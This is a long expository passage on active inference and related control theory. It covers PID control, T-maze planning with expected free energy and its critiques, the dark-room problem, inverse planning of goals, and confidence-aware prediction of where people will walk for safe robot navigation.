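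Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, compared the two kinds of controller on the task of stopping a simulated one-kilogram block at a target on a frictionless surface. The optimal controller, the linear kind described in the last section, estimated the block's motion accurately and stopped it at the target. The active-inference controller also stopped it there, although its estimates were very inaccurate. Its model contained an imaginary spring pulling the block to the target and an imaginary damper slowing it down. When an outside force that neither controller's model included pushed on the block, the optimal controller let it drift away, while the active-inference controller held it in place.

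The active inference controller did better because its action kept building up as long as an error remained. Engineers call this integral control and can add it to an optimal controller too, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of integral control than for active inference.

### Cruise control as inference

Integral control is one part of the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controller, the most common kind in industry. A PID controller measures the error e, the difference between a target and a reading, and produces the output

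u = kp e + ki ∫e dt + kd de/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The constants kp, ki and kd are the gains. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, derive this rule from the free-energy equations in three steps:

- They give the controller a linear model in which the world moves towards the target by itself.
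- They make this imagined pull so strong that the belief stays at the target. For the arm with one joint, that means μ = η.
- They assume that an action changes the reading y, its velocity y′ and its acceleration y″ by equal amounts.

For a constant target, action then changes at the rate

da/dt = π0(η − y) − π1y′ − π2y″

where π0, π1 and π2 are the precisions of the reading, its velocity and its acceleration. Integrating over time gives the PID rule, apart from a constant, with ki = π0, kp = π1 and kd = π2. An engineer who raises a gain is therefore, in this interpretation, telling the controller to trust a signal more.

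Baltieri and Buckley tested a version without the derivative term as the cruise control of a simulated car. It held the car at 10 km/h and returned it to that speed after disturbances, such as wind, that were missing from its model. They acknowledge that the third assumption is false of a real car, but the controller works anyway. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review of the theory, suggests that the derivation could help engineers by making the assumptions of PID control explicit.

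The same equations describe both a woman who intends to pick up a cup and a device that holds a car at 10 km/h, so a good fit to the equations is poor evidence that a system has intentions. In both cases, the modeller decided what the system expects.

### Robots

Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues (2016), in *Active inference and robot control*, used active inference to control the seven-joint arm of a simulated PR2 robot. They varied the noise in the robot's vision and proprioception, and found that its reaches were accurate under some conditions and that the two senses played different roles. This showed that the method can work for an arm with many joints, though a simulation leaves out much of what makes real arms difficult to control. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) surveys later work and notes that the method remains close to established ones, since in one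 limit it becomes a PI controller, which is a PID controller without the derivative term.

De Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, proposes a more ambitious design in which perception, learning, planning and control all use the same kind of local computation. A robot could interrupt or scale back this computation when time or power ran short. De Vries illustrates the design with a team of football-playing robots, but includes no benchmark comparisons with existing methods. The paper gives engineers reasons to try active inference, but it is still unclear whether this would lead to better robots.

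### Does a movement start from a false belief?

Just before a movement, the brain expects an arm at rest to be moving and treats reliable evidence to the contrary as unreliable. Wiese argues that the brain misrepresents the reliability of this evidence, because the signals from the arm are no noisier than before but the brain assigns them a lower precision. The error is useful, because an accurate estimate would keep the arm still. Clark asked why these precision estimates should count as misrepresentations if attention sets them to their optimal values. Wiese replies that they are optimal for moving the body but do not reflect the actual precision of the signals.

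The expectation that the arm is moving may be more like a desire. Someone who wants tea is not mistaken just because there is no tea yet. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the related example of a person under a shower that is too hot. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the water is too hot, and an honest scientist would accept it. The person instead keeps expecting a comfortable shower and turns the tap. Bruineberg concludes that if the brain is like a scientist, it is a crooked one that manipulates the world to protect its favourite theory.

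This seems to be the best reply to the objection, but it changes what the theory claims. In the equations, η is a prior belief, yet it guides action and resists contrary evidence, as a desire does. (Whether all desires can be predictions is a question for the next section.)

### Preventing errors instead of cancelling them

Vance accepts that the mind works to minimise prediction error, but objects to the idea that errors drive the muscles. One reason is that people need to know where their arm is to correct a reach, as they do when a target jumps. According to active inference, the pathways that would carry this information are already being used to predict where the arm is meant to be, and the brain has reduced the weight, or precision, it gives to evidence against that prediction. The brain would have to switch its precisions back and forth several times within one reach, and Vance doubts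 that it could keep track of the intended path while doing so.

Another reason comes from patients who have lost the sensory nerves that report muscle length. Adams and colleagues explain that such patients can still move because the whole prediction, with no signal to compare it with, counts as an error and drives the muscle. But this error does not shrink as the arm approaches its goal, so without vision the patients' movements should be very different from other people's. They often are, but there are exceptions. Rothwell and colleagues described a man in 1982 who could perform many learned hand movements quickly and accurately. Messier and colleagues reported in 2003 that a patient reaching with eyes closed made much larger errors than other people at slow and natural speeds, but not at high speed.

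Perhaps these patients have learned to send different predictions to the spinal cord. Vance replies that Rothwell's patient could still drive his old car but could not learn to drive a new one, which doesn't suggest that his motor system had relearned how to control his muscles.

Vance's alternative keeps the motor commands of optimal control. A command goes straight to the muscles, while a copy of it is used to predict how the movement will feel. If the movement happens, the prediction is correct, so action prevents an error instead of cancelling one. This easily explains the patient in Messier's study, because a fast reach is nearly over before anyone could use feedback to guide it.

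Parr and colleagues discuss patients whose outstretched hands drift and tremble when they close their eyes. They suggest that vision normally compensates for the missing signals, and that without it nothing checks the predictions going to the muscles. This plausibly explains the drifting, but not accurate fast reaches with eyes closed, so this evidence favours Vance's account.

### Catching a fly ball

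A fielder in baseball who runs to catch a fly ball, one hit high into the air, could estimate its speed and direction, calculate where it will land and run there. Clark discusses a much simpler method, which is to run in such a way that the ball seems to rise at a steady rate. To see why this works, ignore air resistance and suppose that the fielder is already standing where the ball will land. Let T be the time of flight, v the ball's horizontal speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. After t seconds, the ball's height is ½gt(T − t) and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). Dividing the first by the second gives the tangent of the angle at which the fielder looks up:

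tan θ = gt / 2v

This grows at a constant rate. If the growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front. By running to keep the rate constant, the fielder arrives in the right place without knowing v, T or where that place is.

In predictive processing terms, the fielder expects a steady rise, and any acceleration is an error that running removes. The PID controller works the same way and needs hardly any model of the ball. Clark takes such cases to show that a predictive brain need not build a detailed inner copy of the world before acting. Baltieri and Buckley agree that an animal may need to model only what matters for its task, and they doubt that an ant simulates the whole area in which it forages. *A tale of two densities* argues that a generative model is itself a control system, which serves to keep the organism within the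 range of states in which it can live. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, by contrast, stresses that the brain tries to work out the hidden causes of its sensations.

The simple method works only while the fielder can see the ball. To make their simulated eye anticipate a target that had passed out of sight, Perrinet and colleagues had to add a level to its model that stored the target's path. A fielder who looks away to avoid running into a wall needs a similar memory of the ball's path.

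## An animal in a maze choosing between a reward and a clue

Reflexes can move a person's arm to where it is predicted to be, but many decisions involve comparing several possible futures. The usual example in active inference is a T-shaped maze. A simulated rat starts at the centre, with a reward in one arm and a penalty in the other. At the foot of the T, a clue shows which arm holds the reward. The rat can gamble on an arm straight away or look at the clue first.

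### The maze as a probability model

In *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (2025), van Oostrum, Langer and Ay describe the maze as a POMDP without a reward function. The hidden state has two parts: the rat's location and the side that holds the reward. The rat always knows where it is, and at first it gives each side a probability of 0.5. The observation table lists what it will find in each place:

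| Location | If the reward is on the left | If the reward is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | Nothing informative | Nothing informative |
| Clue | "Left" | "Right" |
| Left arm | Reward 0.98, penalty 0.02 | Penalty 0.98, reward 0.02 |
| Right arm | Penalty 0.98, reward 0.02 | Reward 0.98, penalty 0.02 |

In the transition table, the rat can move from the centre or the clue to any location, and the move always succeeds. Once it enters an arm, it stays there whatever it tries to do. The reward never changes sides.

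An ordinary POMDP would now add a reward for each state. Active inference instead uses a probability distribution over outcomes, pC(o), which gives preferred outcomes a higher probability. Suppose the logarithm of this probability is 3 higher for the reward than for a neutral outcome, and 3 lower for the penalty. The reward is then e³, or about 20, times as probable as a neutral outcome, and the probabilities are 0.950 for the reward, 0.047 for a neutral outcome and 0.002 for the penalty. These probabilities represent the rat's preferences rather than its forecasts, since it thinks an arm chosen blindly is as likely to hold the penalty as the reward.

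### Expected free energy

The rat scores each course of action π by its expected free energy:

G(π) = −E[KL(q(s|o, π) || q(s|π))] − E[ln pC(o)]

Here q(s|π) is what the rat expects the hidden states to be if it follows π, and q(s|o, π) is what it would believe after also seeing the outcome o. The first average is the information gain, or how far the outcomes are likely to shift the rat's beliefs. The second is the expected log-preference. The rat chooses each course of action with a probability proportional to e⁻ᴳ, so it favours those with a low G. Van Oostrum and colleagues show that G is also the sum of ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the outcomes would be to someone who knew the hidden states, and risk is the divergence of the expected outcomes from the preferred ones.

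Suppose the rat has two moves and the arms are perfectly reliable. If it goes straight to an arm, its expected log-preference is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 3 = 0. It also learns where the reward is, so its belief goes from 0.5 to certainty, a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If it visits the clue first, it gains the same information but can then enter the correct arm, so its expected log-preference is +3. Leaving out a constant shared by both options, G is −0.69 for going straight to an arm and −3.69 for visiting the clue first. The rat is therefore about 20 times as likely to visit the clue first as to go straight to a particular arm.

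The clue is better because the rat learns from it before it has to commit itself. The information gain is the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the choice. An ordinary reward maximiser would take the clue for the same reason. With utilities of 3 and −3, doing so raises its expected utility from 0 to 3. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, stresses that the best policy in a POMDP already seeks useful information in this way.

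### Plans that cannot respond to the clue

The figure of +3 assumes that the rat's second move depends on the clue. Many active-inference papers instead score fixed sequences of moves, which they confusingly call policies. The sequence "clue, then left arm" ends at the penalty half the time, so its expected log-preference is 0, no better than entering an arm blindly.

Van Oostrum and colleagues' worked example shows the effect. Its preferences are weaker, with one nat between reward and neutral and another between neutral and penalty. The sequence "clue, then left arm" gets a probability of 0.083, slightly more than the 0.075 for entering the left arm and staying there. This small advantage exists only because the clue is perfectly reliable and the arms are not. The most probable sequence, at 0.091, is to go to the clue and stay there, because the calculation scores each moment separately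 and so counts the same information twice. But the rat plans again after every move. Once the clue has shown "right", the right arm gets a probability of 0.52 and the left arm only 0.08.

Wei argues that the information term compensates for this lack of foresight. A planner that assumes it will learn nothing on the way assigns no value to a clue. Economists define the value of information as the extra reward a planner can expect if it does anticipate learning. In the two-move maze, that value is 3. Wei proves a bound on how much reward an agent loses by minimising expected free energy, and concludes that the information term brings a short-sighted planner closer to the Bayes-optimal one. On this account, minimising expected free energy approximates ordinary reward maximisation.

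Another solution is sophisticated inference, a recursive method in which the rat takes its own future beliefs into account. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that standard active inference maximises reward one step ahead but no further, while the recursive version does so over any finite number of steps. Both results assume exact inference and apply in the limit where preferences become so strong that information only affects the choice between equally rewarding actions.

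### A clue about something irrelevant

With weaker preferences, the two theories can disagree. Suppose we add a place where the rat can see the top card of a shuffled pack. The card has nothing to do with the reward, but seeing it gains ln 52, or about 3.95 nats. The rat still has two moves:

| Course of action | Expected log-preference | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
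| Straight to an arm | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| Clue, then the arm it indicates | +3 | 0.69 | −3.69 |
| Card, then an arm at random | 0 | 4.64 | −4.64 |

A reward maximiser ignores the card, but the rat that minimises expected free energy prefers to look at it and then accepts an even chance of the penalty. The information term measures how much the rat learns, whether or not the rat can use what it learns. The term is 0.69 for the clue, which has a value of 3, and 3.95 for the card, which has no value. Wei similarly warns that information gain can distract an agent from its task.

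A defender of active inference can reply that this rat's preferences are too weak. If they were +4 and −4, the clue would narrowly win. The modeller could also leave the card out of the rat's model, so that seeing it would teach the rat nothing. Someone who models the rat as a reward maximiser could likewise give it a taste for looking at cards. To test the theories against each other, an experimenter therefore needs to measure the strength of an animal's preferences separately. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, which also uses a simulated rat, suggests a way to do this. If information simply adds to reward, it should be possible to change an animal's sensitivity to one without changing its sensitivity to the other.

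### Does expected free energy follow from the free energy principle?

Friston and colleagues have often argued for expected free energy as follows. An agent that minimises free energy must expect to go on doing so, and hence to choose actions that will keep free energy low. It doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to use an expected value. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept the idea of looking ahead but deny that it leads to this formula. They compare it with what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy, the free energy of the future (FEF):

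FEF = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

G = E[ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

Here p̃ is a model of the world that the preferences have biased. Ordinary free energy and FEF both compare the model with the belief held after an observation, while expected free energy (G) uses the belief held before it. As a result, G is exactly FEF minus the information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the drive to explore is there "by construction" and does not come from minimising free energy.

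They also argue that an agent minimising FEF would avoid information. This depends on how preferences enter the biased model, a convention that varies between definitions according to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026). If preferences modify the probability of an outcome given the state, FEF contains a penalty for information. If they replace the overall probability of each outcome, as in the usual derivation of G, the information terms cancel and FEF is the negative expected log-preference, so the rat would be an ordinary reward maximiser. The rat gets no bonus for looking at the card in either case, so the main conclusion of Millidge and colleagues still holds.

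Another derivation comes from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) presents expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprise of a system's own future states, for systems that settle into a statistical steady state. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, similarly hold that such systems are most likely to take the actions that minimise expected free energy, with the steady-state distribution serving as the preferences. Millidge and colleagues reply that this argument starts from a different quantity, a Gibbs free energy, which needs its own justification. The argument also equates an animal's preferences with the states it usually occupies, which is plausible for a rat's body temperature but less so for its wish to find the reward in an unfamiliar maze.

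Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. It keeps the information gain and reduces to ordinary free energy once an observation has arrived, so one formula covers both perception and planning. However, it also favours outcomes that are unpredictable even to someone who knows the hidden state, so a rat that followed it might spend its time watching static on a screen.

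### Planning as a problem of inference

Control as inference is an older way of turning decisions about ordinary rewards into probability problems. The modeller adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable for success, whose probability rises exponentially with the reward. The agent then supposes that it has succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. Active inference instead builds the goal into a biased model of the world. The difference may be small, since *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from inference-based control.

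An agent that plans by supposing it has succeeded can be too optimistic. In the maze, the weight on entering an arm blindly is the average of e³ and e⁻³, or about 10, while the weight on taking the clue first is e³, or about 20. The rat is only twice as likely to take the clue first as to enter a given arm, because it reasons that if it succeeded, it must have been lucky. Correcting the entropy terms in the calculation stops the rat from treating luck as something it chooses. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that one such correction, due to Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, amounts to adding a term to variational free energy. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) uses corrections of this kind to place active inference in a family of methods that all minimise variational free energy and differ only in their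 entropy terms.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) goes further and derives expected free energy from variational free energy. It multiplies the agent's model by extra factors, called epistemic priors, which favour informative observations among other things. Minimising variational free energy for this enlarged model gives the expected free energy plus a cost for changing beliefs. This shows that planning and perception can share an objective. But the epistemic priors are chosen to produce the information term, so the derivation doesn't show that a free-energy minimiser has to seek information.

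With Nuijten and colleagues' method, the agent visited the clue and found the reward in all 200 runs of a T-maze. With two planners that lacked epistemic priors, it never visited the clue, and found the reward in 48% and 52% of runs. They conclude that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking. This may be true of planners like these, whose planned moves can depend on the agent's location but not on what the clue has shown. But Wei's Bayes-optimal planner takes useful clues without epistemic priors.

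Their other experiments show when the choice of method matters. In a maze where moves could go wrong by chance, a planner that scored fixed sequences visited the clue in 66% of runs and reached the goal in 61%. Sophisticated inference reached the goal in 94% of runs, and the new method reached it in all of them. In a grid where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the new method succeeded 89% of the time. A planner without epistemic priors did equally well, because an agent looking for the door came across the information it needed without seeking it.

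*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) formulates active inference without expected free energy. Kenny treats future states and observations as additional hidden variables and infers them by the same approximate method as the present state. This lets Kenny use a single divergence for both perception and action. For action, the divergence differs from one version of expected free energy by an entropy term. Kenny also separates active inference from the free energy principle, since an engineer can build an agent that plans in this way without accepting any claim about what all living things must do.

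### Agents that do not know their own actions

If the brain sends no motor commands, it may have no direct record of what it has done. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) asks how much this matters for planning. An action-aware agent knows its past moves and only has to compare future ones, whereas an action-unaware agent must first work out from its observations which sequence of moves it has been following, then decide whether to continue with it.

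This is easy in the T-maze, where a rat that finds itself at the clue must have moved there. It is harder when different moves lead to similar observations, or when the agent is still learning what its actions do. The paper compared the two kinds of agent in two simulated navigation tasks, and the action-unaware agents performed about as well as the others. So an agent can manage without a copy of its commands, at least in small grid worlds, but this is not evidence that animals do. Van Oostrum and colleagues add that inferring past actions affects the choice of the next one only if the agent has habits that link the two.

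### Do people choose this way?

*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* compared two models of the choices of 24 people. One model maximised expected utility. The other, based on active inference, also favoured a wide spread of possible outcomes, measured by their entropy. The active-inference model did better, with a probability above 0.99 that it was the more common one in the population, and it explained more of the variance in the choices of 21 of the 24 people. But the difference was small, with an average R² of 0.81 for the active-inference model and 0.78 for the utility model. The entropy of outcomes is part of the risk term, so the result is not evidence that people value information for its own sake.

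Many tasks cannot settle that question. *Active inference and the two-step task* points out that without the incentive to gain information, active inference can behave very much like a reward maximiser, especially on simple tasks. How researchers fit the model also matters. *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making* gave each person separate weights for the three parts of expected free energy. This is a sensible way to describe individual differences, but it no longer treats one nat of information as always worth one nat of preference. With free weights, the model could fit a person who looks at the card as easily as one who ignores it.

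### The dark room

If brains work to avoid surprise, it is puzzling that animals don't find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied to this dark-room problem in 2012 that surprise is relative to a creature's model of the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains the reply in terms of entropy, the long-run average of surprise. An agent minimises its entropy given a particular model, which includes innate expectations, such as having enough sugar in the blood. A hungry animal in a dark room would soon have very surprising sensations. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a person, might well expect to spend long periods in the dark.

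The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has since revived the objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook with that title, gives much the same reply. Another reply is that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that, by this reasoning, an agent whose model favoured dark rooms would also count as optimistic when it sought one out.

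The 2012 reply shows that minimising surprise is compatible with leaving the room. But whether the model predicts that an animal will leave depends on the expectations the modeller gives it. With the preferences used so far, the rat leaves the centre of the maze because staying there has an expected free energy of 0. If it preferred neutral outcomes to rewards, the same equations could predict that it would stay there for ever. The explanation is informative only if independent evidence, for example from physiology, supports the preferences.

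### Wanting as expecting

The reply to the dark-room problem treats what an animal wants as something it expects. The philosopher Colin Klein objects that predictions do not motivate. A student may be certain of failing an exam without wanting to fail or trying to. Clark defended the predictive account of desire in *Beyond Desire?* (2020). In its favour, some predictions do guide action, such as those that move an arm, but a defender must then explain why the student's prediction is different. One possible answer is that the student is only forecasting what will happen, while a desire is a standing expectation that the agent acts to fulfil.

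Much of the technical literature describes preferences as beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) calls preferred outcomes prior beliefs that constrain planning. Da Costa and colleagues describe preferences as an optimism bias, and say that a preference is just something an agent believes it is likely to work towards. But they explain that they use "belief" to mean any probability distribution over a variable of interest, not a belief in the everyday sense. The claim that preferences are beliefs is hardly controversial in this technical sense, and it does not answer Klein's objection.

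The equations separate what an agent wants from what it predicts. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, note that when an agent uses expected free energy, its prior beliefs about outcomes are not part of its generative model. They compare this with another version in which those beliefs are part of the model. Millidge and colleagues likewise recommend that an agent have an accurate model to predict what will happen and a biased copy to represent what it wants.

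The rat needs both preferences and a forecast. Its preferences give the reward a probability of 0.95, but it forecasts a 0.5 chance of finding the reward in an arm chosen blindly. If it used its preferences as its forecast, it would be almost sure of finding the reward in whichever arm it entered and would have no reason to look at the clue.

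## A robot working out where a person is heading

The modeller of the maze decided what the rat wanted and then worked out what it would do. An onlooker usually has to do the reverse and work out what somebody wants from what he is doing. One solution is inverse planning, in which the onlooker asks which goals would make the observed actions sensible and combines the answer with her prior expectations by Bayes' rule. A robot that shares a room with people can use the same calculation to predict where they will walk or what they are reaching for.

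### Guessing the goal of a figure in a maze

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people's guesses about goals follow this calculation. Sixteen people watched a dot move across a grid of 17 by 9 squares. Goal A was in the top right corner, goal B was in the bottom right, and goal C's position varied between displays. A wall extended up from the bottom edge between the dot and the corners. It was solid in some displays and had a gap in others. The animation paused before the dot reached a goal, and people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each one.

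The gap changed what people inferred from the same movement. When the wall was solid, a dot heading to either corner had to go round the top, so people rated A and B about equally. When there was a gap, they thought a dot going round the top was probably not heading for B, because it had passed up a shorter route.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. One assumes that the dot has a single fixed goal. Another allows the goal to change along the way, and a third allows one stop before the final goal. The simplest looks only at the dot's last move and ignores the rest of its path. In a second experiment, people saw a longer path and judged in hindsight what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, they saw complete paths and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting place. The correlations between models and people were:

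| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths point towards their goal most of the time. It failed on a small group of displays in which the latest moves fitted A and B equally well but the dot had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, but the rule gave both goals about the same rating.

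No single model matched people's judgements best in all three experiments. But in each experiment, the model that matched them best was also the one that made the dots' paths most probable, which Baker and colleagues calculated without using anybody's ratings. This is a good partial answer to the objection that the modellers picked whichever kind of goal suited the data. People may therefore choose the kind of goal, as well as the goal itself, to fit what they see.

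The dots had no goals. The experimenters designed their paths and told people that they were watching intelligent aliens. The results are strong evidence that people use a rational-agent model to interpret movement, but they cannot show that the moving thing is a rational agent.

People probably don't use inverse planning alone. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* reports that inverse planning models can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences, costs and habits. But in *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, people who had learned a virtual agent's preferences very accurately did not rely only on those preferences to predict its actions. A combination of goal inference and learning which actions the agent favoured best explained their predictions.

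### The noisily rational model

To infer a goal from an action, the onlooker needs the probability of the action given each goal. If she assumed perfect planning, a single detour would rule a goal out for ever. The usual assumption is the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model, in which people choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(a|g) = exp(βQ(a; g)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′; g))

Here Q(a; g) is the value of action a to someone with goal g in her present position, and the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The coefficient β sets how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she acts at random, and as β grows she almost always does what is best. The rat chose between plans by the same rule, with −G in place of Q and β equal to 1. After each action, the onlooker updates her belief about the goal:

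P(g | a₁, …, aₜ) ∝ P(aₜ|g) P(g | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose a woman is standing in a corridor with one object 3 metres to her left and another 3 metres to her right. She moves in steps of one metre, and a robot has to infer which object she is heading for. Let the value Q of a step be minus the total distance she will walk if she takes that step and then goes straight to her goal. The total is 3 metres if she steps towards her goal and 5 if she steps away from it, so Q is 2 higher for the step towards it.

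At β = 1, someone who wants the left object steps left with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. If the robot starts with equal priors, one step left raises the probability that the person wants the left object to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. At β = 0.1, the robot treats each step as much weaker evidence, so the same two steps raise the probability to only 0.55 and 0.60.

The size of β depends on the units of Q. If the robot measured distance in centimetres instead of metres, it would need a β a hundred times smaller to make the same predictions. Values of β can be compared when the units are the same. In the first maze experiment, the fixed-goal and changing-goal models used the same costs and were compared with the same human ratings, but the fixed-goal model matched them best at β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model at β = 2. The fixed-goal model could not represent a change of mind,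 so it could only treat a sudden turn as noise. A low β may therefore reflect something missing from the model rather than carelessness in the person.

### Learning how far to trust the model

A robot can also treat β as unknown and infer it along with the goal. Suppose it starts by giving β = 1 and β = 0.1 equal probability, and the woman goes left, right, left, right. Whichever object she wants, she has taken two steps towards it and two away. At β = 1 the probability of this sequence is 0.88² × 0.12², or about 0.011. At β = 0.1 it is 0.55² × 0.45², or about 0.061. The probability that β is 0.1 is therefore now 0.061 / (0.061 + 0.011), or about 0.85.

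The robot still can't tell which object she wants, but it has learned that its model predicts her badly. At β = 1, it would predict that she will soon be at one end of the corridor or the other, and might plan to cross the middle, but at β = 0.1 she could be anywhere, so it should keep its distance.

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, used this idea to fly a small quadcopter around a walking person. Earlier researchers had usually called β a rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues reinterpreted it as the robot's confidence in its model of the person. Their quadcopter kept a probability distribution over about ten values of β, gave older evidence less weight, and rejected any position where the predicted probability of a collision was above 1%.

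The experiment used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, replayed to a simulated quadcopter. When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, inferring β made little difference. When people had to step around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the robot that inferred β almost always stayed a safe distance from them. Two robots with fixed β, one at 0.05 and the other at 10, came closer to people and took longer to reach their destinations.

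The comparison has limits, since a recorded person can't react to a robot. The word "safe" in the title also needs qualifying, because the 1% limit applies to the model's predicted collision risk, and the planner rates a whole flight by its riskiest moment. A flight with a 1% risk at each of ten moments would pass the test, though its total risk could be as high as 10%. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic and rely on the robot to replan as the danger gets closer.

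These early robots moved slowly, partly because they took so long to compute their predictions. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) replaces the full calculation with a simulation of 8,192 imagined walkers. The program gives each walker a goal and a β drawn from the robot's current probability distribution, then moves it step by step according to the Boltzmann rule. The real person is likely to be where many of the imagined walkers end up. A graphics processor can move all the walkers at once, so the robot can update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second.

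The 300-fold speedup that Lu and colleagues report is relative to uncompiled code on an ordinary processor. Compiling the code made it about 11 times faster on the same processor, so the graphics processor itself accounts for a factor of nearly 30. In a real room with five people, the robot updated its predictions 11 times a second and moved at an average of 0.7 metres per second.

The robot had some near misses, which Lu and colleagues attributed to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. Some predicted paths went straight through obstacles, and people often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not account for. Faster computation lets a robot correct a bad prediction sooner but doesn't improve its model of the person.

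### A goal that is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the goals that the modeller has listed. Suppose that the woman in the corridor wants neither object and is heading for a door far off to the left. She reaches the left object after three steps and keeps walking. The table compares a robot that takes β to be 1 with one that starts with equal belief in 1 and 0.1:

| Steps to the left | Left object, if β is fixed at 1 | Left object, if β is inferred | Probability that β is 0.1 |
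|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (at the object) | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The robot with a fixed β remains almost certain that she wants the left object, even as she walks away from it. Once she has passed it, another step to the left is an equally bad mistake whichever object she wants, so the odds between the two stay the same however many such steps she takes. The other robot can explain her steps by lowering β, so it stops confidently predicting that she will turn round. But it still gives the left object the highest probability, because the only other object it considers explains these steps no better.

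Fisac and colleagues tested a case like this. People walked to two goals on the robot's list and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list. The robot that inferred β kept about the same distance from people as the robots with a fixed β, but finished several seconds sooner.

A modeller who adds "somewhere else" to the list of goals has to specify how a person going somewhere else would walk, because a goal can gain probability only if it predicts actions. If that person is equally likely to walk in any direction, the new goal makes exactly the same predictions as β = 0.

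### Goals that change

People also change their minds, as the changing-goal model of the dots allowed. The standard model assumes that a person keeps her current goal at each step with probability κ and otherwise switches to another. Before each new observation, the robot therefore shifts a little probability from each goal to the others.

Suppose the woman has taken two steps left, which at β = 1 gives the left object a probability of 0.98, and she then takes one step right. If her goal cannot change, the probability falls only to 0.88, because the step right cancels one of the steps left. If κ is 0.9, the robot first lowers the probability to 0.89, and the step right then lowers it to 0.51, leaving the two objects almost equally likely. A lower κ helps the robot detect a change of mind sooner, but also makes it more likely to mistake a stumble for one.

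*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this kind to a robot that helps a person assemble parts. The robot tracks which part the person is working on and whether she wants to work independently or guide the robot by hand. A wrong guess about how she wants to work could be dangerous, so the robot keeps checking its guess and goes back to working by itself if she took hold of it by accident. In a user study, people trusted this system more than the alternatives and found that it interrupted them less.

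Inferring both β and a changing goal is harder, because either a low β or a change of goal could explain a surprising step. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (Yin, Lu and Mou, 2025) handles this by assuming that its equivalent of β stays constant while the goal may switch at any moment. Under this assumption, a steady walker who turns once has probably changed her goal, while someone who wavers throughout probably has a low β. The method ran about 547 times a second and predicted better than versions that adapted to only one of the two unknowns, or to neither. However, the hardware tests tracked a flying robot and a four-legged one rather than people, whose β may not stay constant, for instance if they start looking at their phones partway.

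### Sharing control of a robot arm

A pedestrian only needs the robot to stay out of her way. Somebody who steers a robot arm with a joystick, perhaps because she can't use her own arm, needs it to help. In shared control, the machine combines her command with its own:

action = (1 − γ) × her command + γ × the machine's command

The machine must infer what she is reaching for and choose γ, its share of the control. Older systems often used a fixed share or acted on the single most probable goal. Acting only on the most probable goal ignores how probable it is. That goal is the same whether two objects have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 or 0.98 and 0.02, but the machine should help much more confidently in the second case.

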